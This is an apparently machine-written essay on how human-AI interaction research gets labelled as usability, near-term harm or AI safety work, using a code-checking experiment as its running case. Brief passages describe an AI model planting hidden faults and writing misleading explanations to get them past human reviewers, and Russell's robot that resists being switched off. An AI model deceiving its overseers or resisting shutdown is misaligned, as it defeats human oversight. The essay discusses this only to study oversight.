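# Why human-AI interaction research is classed as usability or near-term harm work and not as AI safety

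## Human-AI interaction research and the communities around it

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers and how to design systems for them. It draws on computer science, cognitive psychology and human factors, the discipline that fits machines to human abilities. Human-AI interaction is the part of HCI that studies how people use, understand, rely on and correct AI systems. Some researchers in this area study whether a person can notice that an AI system has gone wrong and correct it, which also matters to people who fear that AI could one day escape human control. Universities, companies and funders nonetheless tend to class such studies as product design or research on present-day harm, and seldom as AI safety.

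Agarwal, Forghani and colleagues (2026), in *What is (H)CI*, describe how the field developed. At first, people operated and maintained computers by hand. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, computers became small and accessible enough for non-experts to use them by choice, and interfaces became worth studying. Researchers who had treated users as people processing information on a screen began to study their values and workplaces as well. In participatory design, a movement that began in Scandinavia, future users help to design the system. Generative AI then drew attention to how people collaborate with AI systems, interpret their output and keep control of them. The risks Agarwal and colleagues list include overconfidence among users who have come to trust a system.

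### What a typical study looks like

The usual method is the human-participant study, in which researchers collect data directly from people by experiment, survey, interview or fieldwork. In a fairly typical example, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. An assertion is a line of code that states a rule a correct result must follow and raises an error if the result breaks it.

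Each participant worked through ten items. Each item had a short function, a plain-English description of its purpose, an assertion that was either correct or faulty, and usually a comment explaining the assertion. The comment matched the assertion exactly, added requirements, left some out, did both, or was missing. Combining 26 functions, two kinds of assertion and five kinds of comment gave 260 items. The researchers recorded whether each judgment was right, how long it took and how confident the participant felt.

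One of the functions returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. Its faulty assertion keeps duplicates from the first list, so it raises an error when the function correctly returns [1] for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. Of the participants who saw the correct assertion, 92% recognised it as correct, but only 10% of those who saw the faulty one recognised that it was wrong.

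That was the widest gap, but the pattern held across the experiment. Participants recognised 74% of correct assertions and 49% of faulty ones, which is about chance, and their confidence was near 4 out of 5 in both cases. They took 123 seconds on average to catch a faulty assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one. Comments did not improve accuracy overall. Participants were less accurate with incomplete comments than with exact ones, yet incomplete comments raised their confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 compared with no comment. In a follow-up, ten other programmers thought aloud while they judged five assertions each. When they relied on intuition, they got 7 of 12 judgments wrong.

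The rates may not carry over to newer systems or large programs, because the assertions came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are old models by 2026, and the functions were short exercises. The researchers had registered only their hypotheses about comments in advance, and noticed the gap between correct and faulty assertions during the study.

### CHI, CSCW and FAccT

In computer science, conference papers count about as much as journal articles. The three conferences that matter most here now all belong to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists.

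CHI, the ACM conference on human factors in computing, grew out of a 1982 meeting in Gaithersburg, Maryland, which also led to SIGCHI, the ACM's special interest group for the field. Kumar, Adams and colleagues (2022, *A Chronology of SIGCHI Conferences 1983 to 2022*) date the conference series from December 1983, when the first meeting under the CHI name took place in Boston, while researchers at the University of Cambridge date it from 1982. The Boston proceedings contained 58 papers, on topics such as command languages and user documentation. CHI 2026 received 6,730 papers, 34% more than the year before (Mayer, Freeman and Zaga, 2025, *Insights Into the Papers Track First Round Outcomes*), and accepted 1,702 of them (CHI 2026, *Papers Chairs' Welcome*).

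Authors at CHI propose which subcommittee should review their paper, and their choice is some evidence of how they classify their own work. Usability means how easily, quickly and satisfactorily people can do what they want with a system. User experience also includes how they perceive the system and feel about using it. According to CHI 2026's *Selecting a Subcommittee*, the subcommittee for both takes work that makes technology "more useful, usable, and desirable". That subcommittee received 363 submissions, about 5% of the total. Three subcommittees under the heading "Understanding People", for papers whose main contribution concerns people more than the system, received 1,299, or 19%. The 5% understates usability work at CHI, since papers on health or learning technology can also aim at easier use. Still, most CHI authors do not put usability first when they describe their own work.

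CSCW, the conference on computer-supported cooperative work, studies groups. Its name comes from a mid-1980s workshop where Irene Greif of MIT and Paul Cashman of Digital Equipment Corporation gathered twenty people interested in how people work, according to Grudin's *Computer-Supported Cooperative Work*. About 300 people, 200 of them from industry, attended the first conference in Austin, Texas, in December 1986, according to *CSCW '86 Conference Summary Report* by Krasner, the conference chairman. SIGCHI has co-sponsored CSCW since 1988. The conference now covers social media, crowdsourcing and online communities as well as offices, but its theme is still social. A study of one user working with any number of AI agents is out of scope under its *Call for Papers* for 2026. CSCW could therefore accept a study of how a team of programmers divides the checking of AI-written code, but not a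 study of programmers working alone.

FAccT, the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, is much younger and has different origins. It began as FAT*, held in New York on 23 and 24 February 2018 with 17 peer-reviewed papers, and built on workshops about fairness in machine learning, recommender systems and language processing. From the start, its organisers wanted lawyers and social scientists to take part alongside computer scientists. According to historical notes on FAccT's website and its *Sponsors and Supporters* page, the conference affiliated with the ACM in 2019 and took its present name in 2020.

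Many HCI researchers publish at FAccT, but it is not an HCI conference. Kumar and colleagues do not list it among SIGCHI's 26 sponsored conferences. FAccT's 2026 call for papers mentions human-computer interaction within one of its six focus areas, "experiences and interactions". The program chairs of FAccT (2026) accepted 325 of 985 submissions, and 78 of those accepted (24%) focused mainly on that area. Evaluations of AI systems made up the largest group, with 115.

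Outsiders draw the boundary in different places. Gilbert (2024), in *HCC Is All You Need*, groups CHI, CSCW and FAccT as venues for "human-centered computing", a category that contains HCI. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) compares FAccT and CHI as two separate communities, although it lists HCI among its four authors' backgrounds. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman (2024), in a discussion on a statistics blog, found FAccT similar to CHI in its mix of disciplines but a genre of its own, with more overlap with machine learning. Her description best fits FAccT's own figures.

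The FAccT call's topics also include excessive trust in computer systems, value alignment and "sociotechnical approaches to AI safety", which consider a system together with the people and institutions around it. But it excludes work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns". A study of programmers checking code today clearly qualifies, while a study of how people might lose control of a future system may not, depending on what a reviewer considers hypothetical.

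### The safety community and AI ethics

Catastrophic-risk safety is research meant to prevent AI from causing mass death, loss of human control or extinction, and the safety community consists of the researchers, organisations and funders who identify with it. Francis Rhys Ward's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), written for the University of York, contrasts this community with an older group that also works on "AI safety": engineers who set safety requirements for aircraft systems or self-driving cars and collect evidence that the systems meet them. The newer community, he wrote, concentrates on AI that could match or surpass human intelligence. He used an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable anyone who tries to switch it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Ward found such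 researchers at the companies DeepMind and OpenAI and at institutes such as the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. In 2020, part of the community was already studying existing AI techniques for what they might reveal about later systems. Other people define AI safety more broadly, so the label is disputed.

AI ethics is research on the harms of AI to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and unaccountable decisions. For example, one of the two papers that won awards at the first FAT* conference was a case study of a risk-prediction tool for screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It combined a statistical check of the tool's fairness with an account of the agency that used it. Companies often prefer the term responsible AI, which covers work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safe use of AI systems already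 in service. A responsible AI team may include people from HCI, law and machine learning.

Both HCI and safety researchers use the word "alignment" to mean getting an AI system to do, or try to do, what people want. Hullman describes it as a way to avoid risks "ranging from the mundane to the catastrophic", so a reader can't tell from the word alone which risks an author has in mind.

The standard alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two outputs from a model and choose the better one by a loose criterion such as "most helpful". A statistical model then gives each output a score r that explains the choices. In the common Bradley-Terry version, the probability that an annotator prefers output A to output B is exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)). This probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches one as A's lead grows. Further training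 makes the AI system more likely to produce outputs with high scores. Hullman points out that designers still face questions about people, such as how to lay out the choice and how much information one person can reasonably give. Annotators' errors also carry over into the scores. For example, if annotators prefer a program that looks right to one that is right, the incorrect program will score higher.

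### The code-checking experiment

A simpler experiment than Kaufman and Murali's could use whole programs instead of assertions. Programmers would accept or reject AI-written code, with errors planted by the researchers in some of the programs. Half of the participants, chosen at random, would also see the tool's own explanation of what the code does and why. The researchers would count how many faulty programs each group accepts and how many sound ones it rejects. They need both counts because a participant could catch every error by rejecting everything, which would be useless in practice.

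A company could present this experiment as a product improvement. It would want to know whether explanations make the tool more pleasant and quicker to use, and whether programmers accept more of its suggestions. Published studies already take this approach. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions with or without comments and measured adoption by how closely the submitted code resembled the AI's. The comments made a significant difference at every level of expertise. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, present trust as something that helps new tools spread. Their 34 participants reviewed real code changes with an AI recommendation and varying amounts of explanation. Trust was highest with the fullest explanations, at 3.99 out of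 5, but agreement with the AI peaked at 89% with moderate ones. Neither adoption nor agreement is good in itself, since a programmer who adopts a faulty solution raises the total as much as one who adopts a sound one.

The same data could support a paper about harm to users. Its subject would be overreliance, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and its main figure would be the number of people who end up with broken code they believe works. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) comes close to this version. The participants are business users analysing data, who may have to act on an analysis they cannot read line by line. The researchers primed and paid them to distrust the AI, to test whether they could find flaws at all when they were trying to. The paper also cites earlier findings that both novices and experts find errors in AI-written code hard to detect,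 and that even incorrect explanations make people rely more on an AI's recommendations.

The paper could also be about human oversight, with the programmer as a safeguard, perhaps the last one before the code runs on a system that other people depend on. The rate of missed errors then measures how well that safeguard works. A safety researcher would probably want to replace the accidental errors in the materials with deliberate ones, because an AI system trying to get a flaw past its reviewer would choose one that is hard to see and write an explanation to match. Kaufman and Murali did not test that case, but their participants missed about half of the faulty assertions when no one was trying to fool them, which gives little reason to expect better results against an adversary.

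These descriptions can lead to opposite judgments of the same result. Suppose the explanations make programmers more confident but no more accurate. A product team that tracks satisfaction may well ship them. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), for instance, programmers rated AI-rewritten error messages more readable and less demanding than the standard ones, but did not reliably repair more code with them. A researcher concerned with users would call the added confidence a harm. One concerned with oversight would conclude that the explanations had weakened the check or, at best, not improved it.

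All of these papers can have the same participants, code and statistics. The label depends on which result the authors put first, who they think a missed error would harm, and where they submit the paper. Which label does such work get in practice, why, and does it fit?

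## What makes research count as AI safety

Whether the code-checking experiment counts as AI safety research depends on which criteria one applies. Researchers, funders and companies use at least five, and they often combine several without saying so.

### Five criteria in use

Under the severity criterion, a study counts as safety research if the harm it addresses is large enough. Thresholds vary widely. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked AI specialists what funders should support, defined severe harm as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers only existential catastrophes, which permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, as extinction would. An accident that killed 500 people would meet the survey's definition but not the institute's. Leading AI developers also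 set thresholds in their safety frameworks, which concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026). Most of these frameworks have no threshold at which discrimination, however widespread, obliges the company to act, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

The motive criterion concerns what researchers are mainly trying to do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, defined safety research as work whose primary aim is to minimise the risks of AI rather than to improve its capabilities. It excluded risk reduction that better capabilities would bring anyway. One of its examples was making machine-learning algorithms easier for people to interpret, but only for the sake of safety, so whether work on the same technique counts can depend on why it is done. Motives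 are also hard to check. Silva counts a paper as safety research only if safety is at least a co-equal goal, and had a language model judge this from titles and abstracts, where authors present their aims as they want readers to see them.

Under the method criterion, which is seldom written down, a study counts as AI safety if it uses the field's accepted techniques. In machine learning, that usually means running experiments on AI models and scoring them automatically. Only 1.1% of the safety papers in Silva's sample study people, compared with 10.5% of the ethics papers. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), describes an explicit version of the criterion called the Engineering Conception. It holds that work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards, estimating how likely they are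 and managing the risk. Studying human reviewers is normal in safety engineering, though unusual in machine learning.

Under the marginal-effect criterion, research counts as AI safety if it makes an AI catastrophe less likely than it would be if nobody did the research, regardless of who does it or why. Nobody can measure these probabilities, so in practice people argue about whether the research raises or lowers the risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns about capability externalities, which are gains in AI's general capabilities that result from research done for safety. For example, making models more truthful may also make them more capable in general. The paper proposes that researchers report such side effects alongside their safety results and show that they improved safety by more than it would have improved by default.

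In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found a way to measure part of this criterion. They took the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, found the single dimension along which the models differed most, and used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. This dimension accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers satisfy human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with general capabilities, higher than the average correlation of 67.5% among the capability tests themselves. A developer could therefore train a bigger model and advertise its higher MT-Bench score as progress on safety.

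Ren and colleagues conclude that research goals should count as AI safety only if they can be separated empirically from general capability gains. This test is stricter than asking whether research lowers the risk of catastrophe, since a capability gain might sometimes lower that risk. It is also looser, because a property unrelated to capabilities may have nothing to do with catastrophe.

Finally, people use a community criterion, under which a study is safety research if members of the safety community carry it out, fund it or publish it. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the community's ideas to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and describes the heavy influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats existential risk as a long-term moral priority. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper, turned the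 early philosophical worries into a technical agenda of five problems. One of these, scalable oversight, concerns how people can supervise AI systems when they can't check everything the systems do. The code-checking experiment measures something close to that, but its classification under the community criterion would still depend on who wrote it and where it appeared. The criterion is circular as a definition, but it appeals to busy reviewers because they can apply it in seconds.

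The Future of Life Institute's rule combines severity, effect and motive. Technical research counts if it "could, if successful" help reduce existential risk to extremely low levels. Keeping self-driving cars from colliding does not automatically count, and neither does removing racial discrimination from software that predicts reoffending. Such work can qualify if the researchers have a coherent plan for generalising it to existential risk. Under this rule, the code-checking experiment would count only if its researchers had such a plan.

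### How the term widened

David Krueger (2026), in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, recalls that people worried about existential risk adopted the phrase "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they wanted to make their concern respectable by grouping it with ordinary engineering problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The effort partly worked. When Krueger joined the UK government's AI Safety Institute as a founding research director, his counterpart, Yarin Gal, accepted the label "AI safety" for his own work but not "AI existential safety". People in the community had popularised the longer term to counter the dilution of "AI safety", even though that dilution had seemed useful a few years earlier.

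The terms have kept changing. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "AI alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" as the common name for technical work on existential risk. By 2026 he found people using "AI safety" to mean existential safety again, although the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large panel of experts, covers much more. He also describes some rebranding of "AI safety" as "AI security", after the Trump administration and technology interests used the association between safety and "wokeness" to dismiss a wide range of concerns.

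This account is one insider's memory and includes a guess about other people's motives. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is consistent with it, since the paper is about accidents from badly designed AI systems in general. But the paper would read the same if its writers had cared equally about household robots and superintelligence.

Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gives a different history. She told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always defined safety broadly, and that the UK institute tried to narrow it. Both histories could be accurate about different groups. Albergotti reports that until recently, people who studied algorithmic bias or surveillance saw themselves as working in an entirely separate field from those who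 studied catastrophic risk.

### Safety, existential safety and alignment

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works on existential risk, complained in 2020 that blogs in the community were treating "AI safety", "AI existential safety" and "alignment" as near-synonyms. He uses "AI safety" to mean getting AI systems to avoid risks of any size, in self-driving cars as much as in superintelligences. AI existential safety is an extreme special case of this, preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. He uses "alignment" in its usual sense but distinguishes intent alignment, which is trying to do what someone wants, from impact alignment, which is succeeding.

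Some of his reasons for separating safety from existential safety are practical. He expected that as more people took up the term "AI safety", they would use it in its everyday sense, and a meaning particular to one group would not last. He also thought existential safety deserves attention as an issue distinct from everyday concerns such as car safety. He thought the broad term was worth keeping as well, as a principle around which people with different worries can form alliances.

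Critch also argues against equating alignment with existential safety. He sees alignment as a set of well-defined technical problems that matter for many reasons, and thinks it should have a name "that does not secretly mean" preventing extinction. As far as he knows, the first AI paper on the concept, from 2002, had no connection with existential risk. More importantly, solving alignment might not prevent a catastrophe. Most alignment research considers one person and one AI system, while Critch expects the hardest existential risks to come from many people and many systems interacting. If several banks each had a trading system that did exactly what its owner wanted, the systems could still bring down a market together, and studying any one bank would not reveal the danger. Using one word for both goals makes it harder to notice when a solution to one creates a problem for the other.

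Critch judges a research area by the likely uses of its results, so he can assess its value separately from its researchers' beliefs. For helpfulness to existential safety, he gave human-robot interaction 6 out of 10 and gave preference learning, a core alignment topic, only 1.

### The older tradition of safety engineering

Engineers were making automated systems safer long before anyone talked about AI safety in the existential sense. The engineers Ward described for the University of York had worked on flight-assistance technology before they turned to machine learning. Nancy Leveson, a central figure in this tradition, defines system safety as the management of hazards through analysis, design and management procedures. She includes "human factors and cognitive psychology" in the discipline, along with the licensing of critical staff and the attitudes of managers.

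*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. One is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A component can work exactly as specified and still contribute to an accident, because safety is a property of the whole system, including the people who operate it. Another is that operator error is a product of the operator's environment. If many programmers approve faulty code, an engineer in this tradition would not blame them before looking at what the tool showed them and how much time they had.

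Accident investigators already treat human-AI interaction as a safety issue. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot drove into a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla stressed that drivers must stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both the car and truck drivers, but found that the car's design permitted "overreliance on the automation" by letting the driver disengage for long periods. The vision system could not recognise the truck, and the design did not keep the driver attentive enough to compensate. An HCI researcher might have studied the same weakness as a question about trust in automation.

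Dobbe also says that any person or machine controlling a process needs four things: a goal, a way to act on the system, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. A human controller also needs a model of how the AI behaves. The programmer in the code-checking experiment has the goal of letting only sound code through and can act by rejecting a program. The weak points are observation and the model. Participants in Kaufman and Murali's experiment could see every character of the faulty assertions and still missed about half of the faults. In this framework, a required human sign-off provides little safety unless the person can tell when to refuse. Dobbe cites the concern that such sign-offs become rubber stamps that shift blame onto frontline staff.

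*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a reply to the *International AI Safety Report*, objects that the report mentions system safety, including human factors, but mostly covers technical fixes for models. For Dobbe, an AI system consists of the model, the software that runs it, the interface, and the operators and organisations around it, so a badly designed interface is a defect in the system's safety. This argument is convincing for accidents but weaker for an AI system that works against its overseers, because traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of a component that learns what inspectors look for. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give this as a reason not to define AI safety by engineering methods.

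### Four versions of one experiment

To see how much the criteria disagree, suppose that university researchers run the code-checking experiment on ordinary business software, with faults that an AI system produced by accident. They write it up as a study of overreliance and submit it to CHI. Then suppose three variations:

- In the deceptive version, the model plants the faults on purpose and writes explanations to hide them.
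- In the medical version, nurses take the programmers' place and accept or reject doses that an AI-equipped infusion pump recommends.
- In the last version nothing changes except the introduction, where the authors now write that they want to prevent a catastrophic loss of control over AI.

The table shows whether each version would count as catastrophic-risk safety.

| Criterion | Original | Deceptive model | Medical device | Stated catastrophic motive |
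|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | No | Yes | Possibly | Yes, if readers accept the framing |
| Motive | No | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| Method | No | Partly | No, but yes for device regulators | No |
| Marginal effect | Unclear | Unclear, but more plausible | Unclear | Unclear |
| Community | No | No | No | Possibly |

Making the model deceptive changes how the study is judged on severity, because the study now addresses loss of control, even if the program in the experiment only sorts invoices. The method is also closer to typical safety research, which often involves designing attacks, though the evidence still comes from people. The motive could be AI safety or something else, since a security company might run the identical study because it worries about criminals who hide malicious code, not about rogue AI.

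The method criterion gives different results for medical devices and AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats usability studies of medical devices as safety work, while the label "usability" keeps similar studies out of AI safety. The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) presents usability engineering as a way to make devices safe and effective for the people who will use them. In a draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit, the FDA describes the goal of a human factors assessment as eliminating or reducing use errors that could cause harm or degrade treatment. An HCI researcher who moved from office software to infusion pumps could keep the same methods and be considered a safety researcher by the FDA. Severity depends on scale. One wrong dose kills at most one patient, but a misleading display on thousands of pumps could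 pass the survey's threshold of 100 deaths, though it would still fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

A new introduction changes whether a paper counts as AI safety when judged by motive, even if the data stay the same. It may also help the work qualify for a safety workshop or grant, although the Future of Life Institute's rule would require a plan and not just a sentence. It doesn't change the work's marginal effect unless it brings the results to people who can act on them.

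That effect is unclear in every version because the experiment could improve oversight or just make people more willing to use AI. Researchers could reduce the uncertainty by repeating the experiment with weaker and stronger models, an approach borrowed from Ren and colleagues. If reviewers catch a larger share of faults as models improve, ordinary progress may solve the problem without safety research. If they miss a larger share because the faults become subtler, work on human checking addresses a problem that gets worse as models improve.

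### The cases for a narrow and a broad definition

Policy documents use incompatible definitions of AI safety. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counts discrimination among the harms a safe system must avoid, with SB 1047, a California bill about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy either definition and fail the other. Wang describes safety as a "boundary object", a loosely shared idea that lets groups work together without agreeing on what it means. The lack of an agreed definition becomes a problem when someone has to divide a budget among research areas.

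The best argument for a narrow definition is that money and attention are limited. Albergotti imagines the US agency for workplace safety also having to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions, and doubts that any agency could do all of that. Funders also have reason to be selective because companies will pay for some kinds of safety anyway. They can't sell a car that keeps crashing, but few customers demand protection against extinction. If both kinds of work are called "safety", a grant for safety may fund work that companies would have done without it.

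Diluting the term "safety" also makes it easier to abuse, as the MT-Bench result suggests, and pulls uncontroversial concerns into political fights. A politician who dislikes content moderation may distrust work on bioweapons because both are called "safety". Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, recommended that people name the specific risk they mean.

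Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most developed case for defining AI safety broadly. Under their Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI. They compare this with the Engineering Conception and with a Catastrophic Conception, which covers only or mainly catastrophic harms from future systems. They ask which concept would be best to have, judging each by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether using it would help to reduce harm.

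On the explanatory purpose, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and has no deep connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data. A definition limited to future catastrophes would split such research even where the cause is the same. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of peer-reviewed work, supports them with evidence that the literature already covers a wide range of risks, and proposes treating AI safety as a branch of technological safety in general. The code-checking experiment fits this reasoning well, because the same inattention could let through a broken spreadsheet today and an act of sabotage later.

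For the practical purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine research communities organised around each definition. A community that follows the Safety Conception funds whatever reduces harm most and consults whoever knows how to reduce it. One that follows the Catastrophic Conception rules out some useful projects and experts from the start. They answer the worry that catastrophic risks would lose out under the Safety Conception by arguing that work on those risks would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced more harm than other work, though they suspect that it does not.

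This comparison favours the broad community because it assumes that community can rank projects by merit and considers only what a narrow one would miss. Supporters of a narrow definition fear that a broad community would instead follow public attention and politics. The comparison also largely leaves out a division of labour in which AI ethics researchers, with their own conferences and funders, handle the harms that a narrow safety field excludes. A better objection to that arrangement is that the two fields have unequal influence. Silva argues that whether a harm is classed as "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severe the harm is, and that harm to Black communities is classed as "bias", which triggers no action.

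Even the Safety Conception excludes work that promotes human flourishing without reducing harm, and work that values transparency for its own sake. It would therefore count the code-checking experiment as AI safety if it were framed as a study of overreliance, but not as a study of whether programmers enjoy the tool. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that under the Catastrophic Conception, two papers could report similar experiments and only the one framed around future systems would count. Their own Safety Conception has the same weakness because it also depends on aims, although the aim that matters is reducing harm rather than addressing future systems.

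Much of the disagreement over the word "safety" would go away if people followed Critch and said "existential safety" when they meant it. The dispute over resources would remain, and in that dispute the link to future systems is not just a matter of framing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard the demand for such a link as gatekeeping, since researchers who spell it out tend to already accept the catastrophic view. But it is a factual question whether people who miss a model's honest mistakes would also miss its deliberate ones, and the answer affects how useful the original experiment is to someone worried about loss of control. HCI researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with deliberate mistakes, whatever they believe about extinction.

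## The usability label

If an HCI researcher ran the code-checking experiment with deliberate mistakes, people outside the field would probably still call it usability work. For about forty years, HCI researchers have helped companies make products that people want to use, and many still do. Outsiders therefore have some reason to expect the same of a new HCI paper.

### From cockpits to office software

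HCI grew out of research on people who could not choose their machines. During the Second World War, design flaws in aircraft, including one in an escape hatch, led to thousands of casualties. After the war, aviation psychologists founded the Human Factors Society in the United States. A pilot has to fly whatever plane the air force supplies, so human factors specialists concentrated on preventing errors, speeding up skilled work and shortening training. They took the same approach to the operators of early computers, who set switches and loaded tapes because it was their job.

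Personal computers brought in users who could refuse software they disliked. Someone choosing a word processor in 1983 could buy a rival product or keep their typewriter, so software companies needed to know what confused newcomers. They hired cognitive psychologists, some of whom had turned to computing because academic posts were scarce. Psychologists from industry dominated the programme of the 1983 CHI conference, and half of the papers came from seven organisations, including IBM, Bell Labs and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto.

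The Human Factors Society co-sponsored the 1983 conference but not the ones that followed. Stuart Card, a psychologist at Xerox, later recalled rewriting the 1986 call for papers to emphasise computer science because he feared CHI would turn back into human factors. Human factors researchers continued to study pilots and power-plant operators, whose mistakes can kill, while CHI researchers studied people who could buy a different product. This helps explain why people associate human factors with safety and HCI with products.

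HCI's methods also suited companies with products to sell. At the 1983 conference, John Gould and Clayton Lewis of IBM described a design process in which a team builds a prototype, watches people use it and revises it. In 1990, Jakob Nielsen and Rolf Molich published heuristic evaluation, in which a few specialists check an interface against a short list of rules. Practitioners call such methods "discount" usability testing because they are quick and cheap. Researchers still counted errors, but now weighed them against speed, ease of learning and enjoyment. In a 1984 study of a repetitive task, people preferred a pleasant technique to a faster one. An employer paying clerks by the hour would want the faster technique, but a company selling to the public might do better with the pleasant one.

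### How HCI researchers described their aims

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) gives designers 18 rules for products that use AI, and calls them "AI usability guidelines". The team, mostly from Microsoft, narrowed these down from 168 candidate recommendations found in industry, the press and research papers. The rules cover first use, normal use, moments when the AI is wrong, and changes over time.

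To test the rules, 49 practitioners examined 20 popular products, such as shopping sites, music recommenders and voice assistants. They found 313 cases of a product following a rule and 277 of a product breaking one. The participants' roles are a small sample of the jobs that people with HCI training go on to do. The team recruited them through HCI and design mailing lists at a large software company, and they included 19 researchers, 12 designers and 11 interns from universities in several countries.

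Several of the guidelines matter for human oversight, including those on showing how often the AI may make mistakes (Guideline 2), making its errors easy to correct (Guideline 9), and making clear why it did what it did (Guideline 11). Popular products in 2019 broke Guidelines 2 and 11 more often than they followed them, so they were poor at giving people the information they would need to supervise an AI. They did much better on Guideline 12, which makes products more convenient by having them remember what the user did recently.

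The team's method of choosing rules also favoured consumer products. An early draft had separate rules for telling the user when to take control and for falling back to a human. The team found few examples of either in the 13 products and features they inspected, so they merged both into a rule about what a system should do when it is uncertain. They also dropped the advice to be "especially conservative in the beginning", because it was hard to observe or design for in an interface. These choices were sensible for a general checklist, but an engineer designing a control room would surely keep a rule about when to take control, even if consumer products didn't follow it. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that robot-assisted surgery, semi-autonomous vehicles and financial systems may need their own rules.

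Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a web page for practitioners, presents 18 rules as best practices for designing "AI user experiences". The company's announcement, *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design*, says that its advisory committee on responsible AI coordinates the work, so Microsoft labels the same rules as both user experience and responsible AI. Practitioners tend to have products in mind. Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 designers, product managers and similar staff who had used a similar guidebook to teach colleagues and communicate with other teams. These staff wanted more help deciding what to build, so that their AI products would not fail.

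Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who had been studying how people use software since before CHI existed, had broader aims. Since 1978, engineers had described automation on a ten-level scale, from the person doing everything (level 1) to the computer deciding everything and ignoring the person (level 10). On this scale, more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman put human control and automation on separate axes, so a design can have a lot of both.

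One of Shneiderman's examples is pain relief after surgery. A drip that delivers morphine at a fixed rate has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that chooses doses from sensor readings adds automation but still gives the patient little control. A trigger that the patient squeezes gives more control with little automation, but it has to lock, typically for six to ten minutes, to prevent overdoses. In the design he prefers, the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, sensors and machine learning set a suitable dose, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of the devices.

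Shneiderman wants AI systems to be reliable, safe and trustworthy, and he makes different people responsible for each quality. Engineers make a system reliable through testing and audit trails. Managers make it safe by inviting reports of problems and reviewing near misses. Independent bodies such as regulators, auditors and insurers make it trustworthy. His approach is close to the older tradition of safety engineering, and he cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The designers of one of its automatic control systems believed it could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and pilots received no training in overriding it. Yet the first benefit he promises in his abstract is better human performance "leading to wider adoption", and people worried about catastrophic risk might not welcome wider adoption.

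*Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025), a later account of the framework, describes its aim as "meaningful human oversight throughout the AI lifecycle", but the framework has no way to tell whether oversight is meaningful. Shneiderman says that researchers still need objective measures of control, and that people struggle to stay vigilant when they have little to do. A system with an approval button could appear to give people a high level of control even if they approve everything. To measure how much control people have, researchers need to give them some wrong answers and count how many they catch.

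### Experiments on catching an AI's mistakes

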